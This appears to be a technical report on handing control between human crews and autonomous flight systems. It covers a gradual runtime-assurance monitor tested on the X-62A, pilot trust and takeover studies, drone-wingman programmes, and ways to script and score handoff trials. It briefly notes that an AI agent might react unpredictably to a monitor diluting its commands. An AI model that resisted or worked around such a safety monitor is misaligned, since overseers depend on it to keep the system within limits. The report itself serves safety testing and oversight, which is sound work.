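Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a monitor on the X-62A that takes control gradually. It combines the operator's command, k_d, with a safety manoeuvre, k_b:

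command = (1 − λ)k_d + λk_b, where λ = e^(−βh) while h is zero or more

The safety manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn. The margin, h, is roughly the closest the aircraft would come to a limit if it began that turn immediately, and β determines how sharply the monitor takes over as the margin shrinks. Suppose β is set so that the two commands have equal weight at a margin of 500 feet (an invented figure):

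| Margin | Operator's weight | Monitor's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 feet | 94% | 6% |
| 1,000 feet | 75% | 25% |
| 500 feet | 50% | 50% |
| 250 feet | 29% | 71% |
| 0 feet | 0% | 100% |

This monitor shifts control in response to danger and returns it as soon as the operator steers away from the limit, whereas the experimental ferry's software shifted control according to time.

The researchers completed 14 test scenarios on five flights in September 2024. The monitor supervised a human pilot, who tried to break the limits. It kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and inside a boundary on the map. Measured g-forces briefly exceeded the 4 g limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft did not respond exactly as the simplified model predicted.

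When the pilot kept pushing towards an altitude limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down in a mild force fight. The monitor gained weight near the limit and pushed the aircraft away, which gave weight back to the pilot, who pushed towards the limit again. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the force fight by giving the monitor more authority, but they chose to preserve the pilot's. One run ended when the pilot took over from the monitor, and the paper does not explain why.

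These flights show that a gradual monitor can restrain a determined human in a fighter. The researchers also intend it for AI agents, but an agent might respond differently to having its commands diluted, especially if it never encountered this in training.

### When pilots choose to take over

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, also wanted to know how far pilots would trust an AI while busy with something else. Its Air Combat Evolution programme, which ran the X-62A dogfights, used a two-seat L-29 jet trainer at the University of Iowa to study this. *Automating Flight Control* (Leonida, 2021) describes how the AI generated control inputs and a safety pilot carried them out. DARPA considered borrowing a measure from self-driving cars, miles per disengagement. It also tracked how often the pilot being tested looked away from a battle-management task to check on the AI.

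In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) put nine pilots through live-flight dogfight scenarios in which they managed a mission while monitoring an agent that controlled their aircraft. The researchers recorded disengagements, eye movements and workload, and compared them with conventional ratings of trust. They concluded that these measures could indicate trust in real time, but left open whether the pilots trusted the agent too much, too little or about the right amount.

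That gap matters because a pilot who never looked up would never disengage the AI, and so would score perfectly on miles per disengagement. Slides on the same problem from NDIA, a US defence industry association, propose comparing the pilot's trust with an independent assessment of how the AI has performed in similar situations. A takeover would then count as good judgement if the AI was likely to fail and as excessive caution otherwise.

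The difficulty of the fight may also affect pilots' opinions of an autonomous agent. In *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario* (Lyons, Highland and colleagues, 2022), six Test Pilot School students rated an agent that directed a human pilot in dogfights, and their ratings of its behaviour varied with the difficulty of the opponent.

*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) tested a system to help pilots divide their attention between monitoring the autonomy and other tasks. The system improved task performance, increased trust and reduced workload. The aircraft performed real combat manoeuvres, but the researchers only simulated the AI's control of it. Such an experiment can measure a pilot's decision to take over but cannot reveal a mismatched throttle or a failed disconnection.

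Pilots also take over for reasons that have little to do with danger. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 200 hours of tests of a Canadian light aeroplane that could fly with or without a person on board. The pilot kept a hand over the disengage switch during takeoff and landing. On the ground, pilots sometimes took over because the software taxied too slowly for them. They also preferred to fly some violent test manoeuvres themselves, even though they knew the software could fly them more precisely.

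The two pilots and three engineers judged their past trust by the timing and number of disengagements, but the paper does not give the totals. They made those judgements long after the flights, when they already knew the outcomes, so the trust curves are weaker evidence than the videos of the pilots' hands.

### Operational fighters and helicopters

The VENOM programme is converting six ordinary F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida to fly under AI control. King explains in *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* that engineers used a simulator to check that the AI's commands could not push the aircraft past its limits. The conversion also adds an automatic throttle, so each transfer moves control of the engine as well as the flight surfaces. Testers therefore need to check that the throttle lever matches the engine's power when the pilot takes over, because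 mismatched levers destroyed several of the drones described earlier.

*VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (King, 2026) reports that check flights of the modified aircraft began in June 2026 and that an AI agent first controlled one in July. The pilot flew the takeoff and stood ready to take over, Svan (2026) reported in Stars and Stripes. DARPA (2026) says that the pilot can change between human and AI control with one switch. Pilots can also start and stop specific algorithms, according to an officer quoted in The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026). If they stop only some of them, the switch position alone may not show which functions the AI still controls. Similar uncertainty about what the automation controlled was part of the problem on Aeroflot 593.

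In Sweden, an AI agent called Centaur, from the German company Helsing, controlled a Gripen E fighter on three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025. On the last flight it faced a real Gripen D. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft for long-range combat and cued the pilot to fire. The pilot still controls the weapon under this arrangement, but needs independent information about the target. Without it, the pilot's approval could be as meaningless as some approvals in the Patriot cases.

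Optionally piloted Black Hawk helicopters can fly with or without pilots. In February 2022, one flew for about 30 minutes over Fort Campbell, Kentucky, with nobody on board. In a later demonstration in Arizona, pilots landed, gave full control to the flight computer and got out. The helicopter then carried medical supplies for 83 miles. Handing over control on the ground leaves time to check the settings, but once the pilots have left, they cannot correct a mistake from the cockpit.

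In August 2025, a National Guard sergeant with less than an hour's training used a tablet to plan and command Black Hawk missions during an exercise in Michigan. This is better evidence about ordinary users than a test pilot's flight. It shows that a novice can direct a helicopter that is working normally, which requires much less knowledge than taking over a malfunctioning one.

### Long voyages

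The U.S. military tested long-distance autonomy at sea with two converted supply ships. The Ranger travelled about 4,700 nautical miles from the Gulf Coast to California in 2020, 97 percent of it in autonomous mode. The Nomad followed in 2021, travelling 4,421 nautical miles, 98 percent of it autonomously. Both ships had people on board, who steered them through the Panama Canal.

The remaining distances were about 141 and 88 nautical miles. The canal is about 43 nautical miles long, so planned manual steering there could account for roughly a third of the first figure and half of the second. Without a count of the transfers of control, we can't tell whether the rest was one long handoff or dozens of urgent takeovers.

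A ship's crew in open water usually has more time to react than a fighter's crew. They have much less time in harbours or during towing, as in June 2025, when a drone boat capsized its support boat. DARPA's *Defiant*, a 180-foot ship christened in August 2025, has no accommodation for a crew, so its own software or a remote operator has to handle any emergency.

### Who commands a drone wingman

The U.S. Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is developing uncrewed jets that take orders from the pilot of a crewed fighter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) distinguishes two layers of software. Flight autonomy, which includes the autopilot, handles the basics of flying. Mission autonomy turns a person's general instructions into specific manoeuvres and directs the flight software. Shield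 AI and Collins Aerospace are developing mission software for the programme. Because the layers are separate, developers can replace the mission software without rewriting the autopilot, although testers still have to check that the new combination works.

The Aviationist (2026) describes a possible flight in which the drone would taxi, take off and patrol along preset waypoints by itself. A person would then assign it a combat task, such as releasing a weapon or acting as a distant sensor, and it would return and land autonomously. People would direct the aircraft throughout without steering it. If a ground operator passed control of the drone to a fighter pilot, the pilot would need to know its current task and permissions much more than the position of its controls.

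Researchers have used substitute aircraft to rehearse commanding autonomous aircraft from a crewed one. The Operator Performance Laboratory (2024) at the University of Iowa described tests in which a person aboard an L-39 jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-controlled L-29s. In May 2026, the laboratory described a similar demonstration in which the crew of one aircraft commanded two surrogate drone wingmen from a tablet. The wingmen launched, patrolled, fought virtual enemies and returned under autonomous control.

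Military users have started to fly the drones themselves. The U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* describes how testing is divided among the manufacturers, evaluators at Edwards and an Experimental Operations Unit based at Nellis. In April 2026, airmen from that unit flew several sorties from Edwards with Anduril's YFQ-44A without relying on engineers or test pilots to operate it. The sorties focused on deploying and maintaining the drones, so they provide little evidence about transfers of control during combat.

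### A crash without a handoff

On 6 April 2026, a General Atomics YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from the company's airport in California. Nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Flights resumed on 20 May after a software change, according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*.

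An aircraft's weight determines how much lift it needs, and its centre of gravity affects how strongly a movement of the control surfaces raises or lowers the nose. An autopilot with the wrong values for these can therefore give the wrong command. The aircraft could then crash even if everyone agreed that the autopilot was in control.

In the 2012 MQ-9 crash, by contrast, the wrong value came from the receiving station, so a check during the handoff could have caught it. The public explanation of the YFQ-42A crash mentions no change of control. A full accident report could still reveal a related weakness, such as an operator who noticed the problem but had no way to intervene. Until there is evidence of that, the crash should count toward the autopilot's safety record, not as a failed handoff.

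### The missing counts

The trials' organisers have published enough to show that transfers can work, but rarely enough to calculate how often they do.

| Trial | Published | Most useful missing number |
|---|---|---|
| X-62A dogfights | 21 flights, no pilot takeovers | Safety trips |
| X-62A intercepts, 2026 | 27 intercepts in eight flights | Takeovers and safety trips |
| Gradual monitor on the X-62A | 14 scenarios in five flights | Takeovers across all the runs |
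| VENOM | Dates of the first flights | AI-controlled hours and takeovers |
| Canadian light aeroplane | About 200 hours | Disengagements, with reasons |
| Ranger and Nomad | 97 and 98 percent of distance in autonomous mode | Unplanned takeovers |

The most valuable figure would be the number of unplanned transfers of control per hour of autonomous operation, with pilot takeovers and automatic disengagements listed separately. The reasons for the transfers matter almost as much, because ten takeovers to avoid a collision would be a reason to stop flying, but the same number by impatient pilots on a taxiway would be a minor design complaint.

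Organisers could also replay each takeover in a simulator to estimate what the AI would have done if the pilot had waited. Counting the times a pilot should have taken over but did not would be harder, because someone would have to search recordings of apparently uneventful flights. That count would also reveal the most about ordinary crews, who will watch the software for much longer than a test pilot does and have less reason to expect it to fail.

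## Writing transfers of control into human-in-the-loop trials

Flight trials mostly record the transfers that happen to occur, and few of those go wrong, so testers have to write a bad transfer into the trial to find out how ordinary crews handle one. They decide in advance who will hold control, what will go wrong and what the crew should do, and they have to keep the crew from guessing it is coming.

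### Finding events before the trial

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, set out a way to find weak points in a team of people and AI while engineers can still change the design. It has five steps:

1. Draw the task as a diagram, with a separate lane for each person and machine.
2. Mark every arrow that crosses from one lane to another. Each one is an interaction that could fail.
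3. Apply a general list of failure types to each interaction.
4. Rewrite the relevant failures for the particular system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The general list comes from two "lenses", or sets of questions. One covers whether people use the machine's output as its designers intended, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it. The other covers the machine's accuracy, bias, variability, stability, handling of uncertainty and robustness. An unstable system, for instance, changes its output a lot after a small change in its input.

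The command-and-control example mentioned in the paper's abstract is a fictional airport where an AI tool recommends the order of landings. A real incident inspired it. In December 2023, a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft with a fuel emergency sooner. In one of the example's failures, the controller can't understand the tool's recommendation in time. This could happen because the data is unfamiliar or the recommendation keeps changing. Afterwards, the controller either ignores the tool or follows it blindly.

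Control never changes hands in this example, because the controller makes every decision. Larwood and colleagues also leave a way to examine timing to later work. Testers of handoffs need one, and they can borrow it from system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the hazard analysis that Hobbs and Heiner's team applied to an AI wingman. STPA covers commands that come at the wrong time, such as a message granting control of a drone that arrives after the crew has turned to another aircraft.

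The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the use of this kind of analysis on an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. The aircraft had been through the mandatory safety processes but not yet its flight tests. A team of experts found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. They found that some procedures for handing control between human and software were ambiguous, and that the manoeuvre meant to make the transition safe was possibly unsafe itself. The guidebook doesn't say how many of the 50 issues involved handoffs, and it warns that the quality of results varies widely with the analysts' expertise.

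Some failures the analysis finds do not belong in a trial with a crew, because no response could have helped and the trial would test only the design. For example, nothing the F-35A pilot in Alaska did could have helped once the software had changed modes.

### What the script fixes

For each event, the script needs six entries:

- The holder before and after the transfer, function by function. "Software, then nobody" is a valid entry.
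- The trigger, which should be a state of the mission. A trigger set for minute 20 might catch one crew in the middle of an attack and another still searching.
- The cue, meaning what the crew will see and hear, and what the testers will withhold.
- The mission event that the transfer falls against.
- The correct response, agreed with experienced crews before the trial. Otherwise the testers will judge people with hindsight, as Hawley thought the Army had judged Patriot's tactical director.
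- The condition for stopping.

The trigger for a transfer of control should depend on things the script controls, such as a target driving onto a bridge. If the transfer started whenever a crew fell behind, weaker crews would get harder transfers. Some crews will never reach the state the transfer requires, and testers should record those transfers as undelivered instead of forcing them.

### Eight events for a crew with four wingmen

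In this invented example, a crew of two supervises four simulated drone wingmen that are looking for a mobile missile launcher. The wingmen normally fly themselves. During a lull, the crew has no deadline in the next three minutes and no radio call to answer. During a peak, the crew is following a moving launcher and has a radio call to answer.

The script has four kinds of transfer, one for each failure: silent disengagement (S), a force fight (F), unclear responsibility for an engagement (E), and a request to take control (R) that is harmless or badly timed depending on when it arrives. Each crew experiences every kind once during a lull and once during a peak, for a total of eight events per crew and 96 across twelve crews.

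| Event | Holder before and after | Trigger | Cue | Mission event | Correct response | Stop the event when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, lull | Software, then nobody (steering only) | Wingman 2 starts a new patrol leg | No alarm; the map shows it drifting | Quiet search | Notice the drift, give a heading, check that it turns | It is 3 miles from another aircraft, or after 3 minutes |
| S, peak | Same | Same, once the launcher is moving | Same | Launcher moving, call waiting | Same, without losing the launcher | Same |
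| F, lull | Software, then crew and software together | Crew turns Wingman 1 after a scripted request to move it | Display reads "crew control", but the aircraft turns back to its stored route | Quiet search | Cancel the stored route instead of repeating the turn | It is 3 miles from another aircraft, or after 2 minutes |
| F, peak | Same | Same, once the launcher is moving | Same | Launcher moving, call waiting | Same, without losing the launcher | Same |
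| E, lull | Another crew, then this crew | Other crew offers Wingman 3, which is watching a parked launcher | Briefing covers target and weapon, but not that the approval to fire has expired | No attack possible yet | Ask who approved the attack and whether the approval stands; hold fire until then | Crew orders a launch, or after 5 minutes |
| E, peak | Same | Same, with the launcher moving | Same | Clear shot available, call waiting | Same | Same |
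| R, lull | Software, then crew | Wingman 4 is 90 seconds from a jammed area | Tone and message asking the crew to take control | Quiet search | Accept, check its route, turn it away | It enters the jammed area |
| R, peak | Same | Same, once the launcher is moving | Same | Launcher moving, call waiting | Same, or send it to a holding point until someone is free | Same |

Within each pair, the fault and the cue stay the same while the crew's other work changes. The second time, the testers should also use a different wingman and direction of drift so that the crew doesn't recognise the event.

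When an event reaches its stopping condition, the simulator quietly restores normal control and the mission continues, because losing a wingman would change every later event for that crew. In the E events, the simulator records an order to launch but doesn't carry it out. The trial also needs a stop phrase that isn't in the script, so that nobody mistakes a real emergency for part of the exercise.

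Testers can check most of this before a crew arrives. The Department of Defense recommends automating tests of failures such as lost networks and two users acting at once. The same tests would show whether each trigger fires and whether the fault appears as written.

### The order of events

Crews improve with practice, just as the drivers took over a second faster the second time. Counterbalancing varies the order of events across crews so that practice and tiredness don't favour one condition. Eight events have 40,320 possible orders, but four well-chosen orders can be enough for twelve crews.

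In the plan below, each of the three crews flies two missions, and each mission includes one event of each kind. The second mission reverses the order of events and swaps lulls and peaks. The last column lists the two kinds of event that each crew meets at a lull in its first mission.

| Crews | First mission | Second mission | At a lull first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | S F R E | E R F S | S and F; S and E; R and E |
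| 4, 5, 6 | F E S R | R S E F | F and E; F and R; S and R |
| 7, 8, 9 | E R F S | S F R E | E and F; E and S; R and S |
| 10, 11, 12 | R S E F | F E S R | R and E; R and F; S and F |

Across all twelve crews, the lull and peak versions of each kind of transfer have the same average position, 4.5 out of eight, so steady improvement can't make either version look easier. Within a mission, each kind also directly follows each of the others equally often.

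Sudden learning is harder to deal with. A crew that has been caught by a stored route may check for one every time afterwards, making its second force fight easy whether it comes at a lull or a peak. The plan spreads this effect evenly between the two versions, but the effect can still hide a real difference between them. Only a crew's first event is a complete surprise. Each kind comes first for three crews, so the testers should report those first encounters separately and not expect much precision from them.

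### Decoys

Without other transfers in the mission, crews would soon learn to expect a fault whenever control changes. Six of the eight events contain a fault (the R events are genuine requests), so a crew would be right to be suspicious three times out of four. Adding three fault-free decoys for each event brings the total to 32 transfers and lowers the share with a fault to about 19 percent.

The decoys have to start like the real events. For example, a wingman leaves its patrol leg to avoid a storm and returns on its own. The crew turns another wingman, and its software releases control at once. In other decoys, the other crew hands over a drone with a complete briefing and a valid approval, or the software requests a takeover at a convenient moment. Decoys also expose crews who question everything, who would catch every fault but might be too slow to complete a mission.

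Thirty-two transfers over two two-hour missions works out to one every seven and a half minutes, far more often than most real crews see. Fewer decoys would make the pace more natural but the faults easier to predict. Longer missions would help with both problems, if the testers can get the crews for a whole day. Even then, people who meet six faults in a day will be more alert than people who meet one in a year, so a trial like this will probably overestimate how often crews in service notice a silent disengagement.

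The briefing before the trial matters too. Pizziol and colleagues' pilots knew that the experiment was about conflicts with the autopilot, and most still missed one of the conflicts. A less revealing briefing could truthfully say that the trial is about managing several drones and that equipment may fail, as it does in service. Once a crew has finished, the testers should explain what they withheld. If all twelve crews come from one squadron, they will talk, so it is worth asking them not to discuss the events with each other until the last crew has flown.

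### Playing the other crew

In the E events, confederates who work for the test team play the second crew. If real participants filled that role, every briefing would be different, and nobody could tell whether the receiving crew had missed something or had never been told it. Confederates should be qualified operators, because participants will notice someone who gets the jargon wrong.

The confederates need a fixed briefing and a set of permitted answers. They volunteer nothing beyond the briefing, but they answer direct questions truthfully, since otherwise a crew that correctly asks a question would gain nothing by it. If the script doesn't cover a question, they can say "stand by" and consult the trial director.

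A confederate who knows that the approval has expired may hesitate or sound too casual. One remedy is to give the confederate a briefing card that does not mention the approval or reveal whether the transfer is an event or a decoy. If the crew asks about the approval, the director supplies the answer.

Real paperwork can make the handover more convincing. On the MOD's form for changing Watchkeeper commanders, the incoming commander fills in the ground station's details and the outgoing commander fills in the aircraft's. A confederate playing the outgoing commander could leave a gap in the aircraft's column while the participant is busy filling in the ground station's.

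Using confederates to hand over control makes the trial fairer, but the trial then tests only how crews receive control. Tired crews at the end of a shift leave out things that no scriptwriter will predict. A few additional handovers between two participating crews would show what they leave out.

### What official guidance asks for

The Pentagon has published several documents that a test team would consult, and they differ in how directly they deal with transfers.

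The first version of the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) came out in February 2025 and covers testing during development. It lists human-machine teaming and calibrated trust (trust that matches the system's reliability) among the areas where early testing can avoid expensive rework. That June, Jordan and Sparrow (2025) invited readers of *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* to help with a second version.

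The guidebook on autonomous systems followed in September 2025 and is more specific. In it, the Department of Defense asks for clear, testable requirements on authority, responsibility and handoff protocols between people and autonomous systems, and recommends testing under stress, workload and fatigue. But the guidebook's chapter on human-autonomy teams has no sample handoff scenario and no pass/fail standard for handoffs.

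For systems with a person on the loop, the chapter recommends testing whether the system detects anomalies and alerts people, and whether they respond. A plan limited to those tests would miss a silent disengagement, which produces no alert. The guidebook also excludes automation of tasks on human-operated systems, which seems to leave out an ordinary autopilot like the one at Nagoya. Programmes can decline to follow the guidebook's advice.

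The Department of Defense's binding *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, governs testing by military users before a system enters service. It requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it goes outside its expected limits, and whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent a bad outcome. The S and F events in the example would provide direct evidence on both.

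However, the manual never mentions handoffs or transfers of control, so a programme could comply without including one in its trials. It also doesn't yet apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, so it would exclude agents that learned to dogfight in simulation. Where Directive 3000.09 applies, test plans must also satisfy that directive, which was due for revision in 2026.

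MIL-STD-1472 is the U.S. military's standard for human engineering. Intertek Inform's *MIL-STD-1472 Revision H* (2020) lists that revision, 456 pages long, as the current one. The section on information systems, reproduced in Astro UXDS's *MIL-STD-1472 Compliance* (2022), an audit of a design toolkit for space software, contains three rules that bear on transfers:

- Users must have access to the system's operating mode, either automatically or on request.
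- The system must provide the status of its alarms where responsibility may pass from one user to another, as at a change of shift.
- If one user pre-empts another, the second must be able to resume at the same point without losing information.

The first rule would allow a system to show its mode only when someone opens a menu, which won't help a crew that doesn't suspect a change. The second is nearly a handover rule, but it covers only alarms, not pending commands or approvals. The third doesn't require a display of who has control. Astro UXDS also marked pre-emption as not applicable to its toolkit, which leaves it to whoever builds the finished application. A test team should find out early whether anybody has taken responsibility for it.

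Taken together, the documents give testers good grounds for demanding a trial of transfers, but they will have to write the events themselves.

### Simulators and live aircraft

The S and F events are dangerous by design because the crew gets no warning, or a misleading one, when the aircraft is not going where it should. In a simulator, testers can let the mistake continue to its end. The Department of Defense requires test strategies to include simulation for infrequent and dangerous conditions, and wants testers to combine live and simulated systems so that they can explore failures safely.

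But a simulator contains only the faults its builders knew about. The F-35 simulator did not reproduce the aircraft's behaviour in the Eglin crash, and a simulated console would not have had the wrongly calibrated throttle that brought down an MQ-9 in 2012. Participants also know that nobody will die, which may make them slower to intervene or more willing to let a wingman drift while they chase the launcher.

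Live aircraft have real delays, real weather and real consoles. The R events could go ahead with few changes, as could the E events if the weapon is simulated. For the S and F events, somebody outside the crew has to be ready to take over, and the stopping distance has to allow for that person's reactions. If two aircraft are closing at 200 metres a second, and the safety pilot needs 5 seconds to take control and 10 to turn away, the event must stop at least 3 kilometres out, plus a margin. (These figures are invented.)

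If the safety pilot steps in and ends the event after 40 seconds, the testers can't know whether the crew would have noticed at 45. They should record that the event ended before the crew responded, not that the crew failed to respond.

Runtime assurance, the automatic monitoring used on the X-62A, could replace some of the safety pilot's work. The Department of Defense recommends it partly because it allows more aggressive testing and quick takeovers and restarts. But control transfers again when a monitor intervenes, so the script needs an entry for that too. A crew that knows about the monitor may also watch the aircraft less carefully, which would add a hazard to the trial or remove a protection, compared with the fielded system.

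Most programmes can sensibly run all eight events with all twelve crews in a simulator, then repeat the R and E events and one carefully limited S event in the air with two or three of the crews. The flights can show whether the simulator left out something that matters, such as a link delay that makes a drifting wingman harder to notice, but there are too few of them to establish how often crews make mistakes. If the simulator did leave something out, the testers should correct it and run the affected events again with crews who haven't seen them.

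## Measuring the quality of a handoff

Testers should decide how to score the 96 scripted transfers before the first crew arrives, or they will be tempted to pick the numbers that make the system look good. The Department of Defense says in its September 2025 guidebook that its models and measures for human-autonomy teams are not yet comprehensive or mature. It also expects that validating measures of awareness and role clarity will need significant investment. Still, a simulator's logs, a few cameras and some well-timed questions can capture most of what matters.

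### Seven measures

| Measure | Definition | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Time to acknowledge | From the request until the receiver accepts | Audio, chat log or button press |
| Time to first effective command | From the switch until the receiver gives a command that moves the vehicle as intended | Station and vehicle logs |
| Match of settings | Controls and stored values at the receiving station that differ from those in force at the switch | Snapshot of both stations and the vehicle |
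| Seconds of opposing inputs | Total time in which two controllers command opposite movements | Command logs |
| Deviation | Greatest distance from the intended path, and time taken to return to it | Position log |
| Mission loss | Other work that the crew drops or delays | Video, radio and task logs |
| Knowledge of the holder | Whether each party can correctly name who or what controls each function | Questions and recorded speech |

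Nobody makes a request before a silent disengagement, so timing starts when the software disengages. All the recorders must use the same clock. If the link has a delay, testers should log both when a command leaves the station and when the vehicle carries it out. Otherwise, they will count the link delay as part of the crew's response time.

Testers should list the mismatched settings instead of reporting a percentage, because a station with 19 of 20 settings correct scores 95 percent even if the wrong one is the lever that stopped the engine at Nogales. They should also compare the signal each control sends, since checking only positions would have missed the badly calibrated throttles.

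For opposing inputs, let u₁ and u₂ be the two controllers' commands on the same axis, such as nose up or down. The measure is the total time for which:

u₁ × u₂ < 0, and both |u₁| and |u₂| are greater than d

The product is negative when the commands have opposite signs, and the threshold d excludes small stick movements. At Nagoya, this count would have stopped when the autopilots disconnected, although the stabiliser was still far out of position. Testers therefore also need to record the trim when the conflict ends.

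Deviation has to be measured against a baseline, because a vehicle drifts slightly even in normal operation. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a method that measures a team's people and machines before, during and after a disturbance. The committee considered it promising but wanted more validation. The same three periods can be used to measure a handoff, and the decoys in the trial allow comparison with transfers in which nothing went wrong.

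Mission loss, such as the number of seconds for which the crew lost sight of the launcher, should never be the only measure. Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) point out in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* that mission outcomes alone cannot identify a team's vulnerabilities. For example, a crew could lose track for a full minute of who was steering a wingman and still find the launcher.

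### A control gap that the log misses

Suppose one crew passes control of a drone to another. The first crew believes it releases control at 1.0 second, the system switches control at 2.0 seconds, and the second crew believes it has control from 4.0 seconds.

| Time | Giver believes the holder is | System obeys | Receiver believes the holder is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1.0 s | Giver | Giver | Giver |
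| 1.0 to 2.0 s | Receiver | Giver | Giver |
| 2.0 to 4.0 s | Receiver | Receiver | Giver |
| After 4.0 s | Receiver | Receiver | Receiver |

From 1.0 to 4.0 seconds, each crew thinks the other is flying. The control gap is:

4.0 − 1.0 = 3.0 seconds

The system log shows no gap, because the drone was always set to accept commands from a station. At 100 metres a second, the drone would travel 300 metres with nobody attending to it. This gap in attention doesn't depend on when the switch happens, so a faster switch would shorten it only if it also changed what the crews believed.

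In the reverse case, the receiver believes they have control from 1.0 second, and the giver believes they still have it until 4.0 seconds. Subtracting the giver's time from the receiver's, as before, gives 1.0 − 4.0 = −3.0 seconds, and the minus sign means an overlap. The drone ignores the receiver's commands until the system switches at 2.0 seconds. The receiver may respond by commanding a sharper turn, which takes effect at the switch. For the next two seconds, the drone ignores the giver's commands. If the system accepted commands from both stations, the overlap could become a force fight.

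People's beliefs about who has control are harder to time than switches. Testers can use a spoken "I have control" or hands leaving the controls as markers, but people can say the words from habit before they have taken in the situation. Testers can also replay the event right after it ends and ask each person to stop the recording at the moment they thought control had moved, although hindsight may shift the answer. If the timing of each belief is uncertain by half a second either way, the gap in the example is between 2 and 4 seconds, and testers should report that range.

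The test team should make a separate timeline for each function. On the USS John S. McCain, two sailors shared an understanding of the throttles, but neither knew which station had steering control.

### Questions during a freeze

The best-known way to test what operators know is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), devised by the engineer Mica Endsley. The simulation freezes at a moment the operator can't predict, and the displays go blank. The operator then answers questions about the situation, and the testers check the answers against the simulator's record. To test a handoff, they might ask who is steering each wingman, which commands are pending, and where Wingman 2 will be in a minute.

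Two objections to SAGAT are that freezing interrupts the task and that blank screens test memory. Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, found little support for either. Endsley compared SAGAT with its main alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which the mission continues and the displays stay on. The operator first signals that they are ready for a question. The delay before that signal indicates workload, and the time taken to answer indicates awareness, on the theory that knowing where to look is part of being aware.

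SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance about equally well, but SAGAT detected differences between experimental conditions in 94 percent of studies and SPAM in 64 percent. SPAM also had more trouble with intrusiveness. Endsley developed SAGAT and so has a stake in the comparison. However, *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, found that SAGAT had the most extensive evidence of validity among 38 tools, while most of the others had limited evidence. It also found some concerns about SAGAT's usability. SAGAT's scores seem stable too. When Endsley and Bolstad tested four pilots twice in the 1990s, the correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.92 to 0.99, though four pilots are too few to settle the matter.

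Asking who has control can alert a crew to a handoff they missed, a problem that general studies of intrusiveness don't address. A crew that hadn't noticed a silent disengagement will check Wingman 2 as soon as the simulation resumes if the question was "Who is steering Wingman 2?" SPAM gives the same hint while the simulation is still running. Testers can reduce this effect by asking about all four wingmen every time and freezing only when an event reaches its stopping condition, so that the question can't speed up the response. They could also run each crew's first mission without freezes, because crews who have answered such questions once will probably keep closer track of who has control. In flight, where nobody can freeze the aircraft, the practical options are SPAM or a replay afterwards.

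Operators can also rate their own awareness, which takes seconds and doesn't interrupt their work. But they can't report what they don't know they have missed. The relief pilot in the 2009 Predator crash might have given a high rating until shortly before impact.

Even a good awareness score only partly predicts what a crew will do. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 87 studies and found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. A crew member can know exactly who has control and still choose the wrong response, or can copy a colleague's correct action without understanding it.

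### Workload ratings

Test pilots have used the Bedford scale for decades to rate how much spare capacity they had during a task. They answer a few yes-or-no questions to reach a rating from 1, for insignificant workload, to 10, for abandoning the task. With NASA's Task Load Index (TLX), users instead rate six aspects of workload, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Such ratings respond to real changes in a task. In Parasuraman and colleagues' simulation, for example, they fell when software took over some of the work.

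Workload ratings collected after an event rely on the crew's memory, while asking for them during the event adds to the workload. A low rating can also mean that the crew missed the problem. A silent disengagement creates no work if nobody notices it, so the crew that performs worst may report the easiest handoff. Testers should therefore read workload ratings alongside the results of the event. If two crews both recover a wingman, but one rates the workload 3 and the other 9, the second crew had little capacity left for another emergency.

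### Why the fastest crew may not be the best

Takeover time is probably popular because it is easy to record and gives a single number, but it doesn't measure whether the response was correct. The pilot in the 2016 Nevada crash reacted promptly to the unexpected climb but selected a setting that turned off stall protection. In the trial's force fights, a crew that repeats its turn after 2 seconds gets a better time than one that spends 8 seconds finding and cancelling the stored route. When an approval to fire has expired, the crew should wait rather than act quickly.

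Average response times leave out crews who never respond, so they can also favour the wrong design. Suppose twelve crews using one display all notice a fault, after 10 seconds on average. With a second display, six crews notice it after 5 seconds and six never do. The second display is plainly worse but has the shorter average time. The share of crews who had responded effectively by 5, 10, 20 and 40 seconds is a more informative measure.

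Combining all the measures into a composite score doesn't solve the problem. Imagine that one design earns 95 points out of 100 on 95 handoffs and destroys the aircraft on the last, scoring zero. Its average is:

(95 × 95 + 0) / 96 = 94.0

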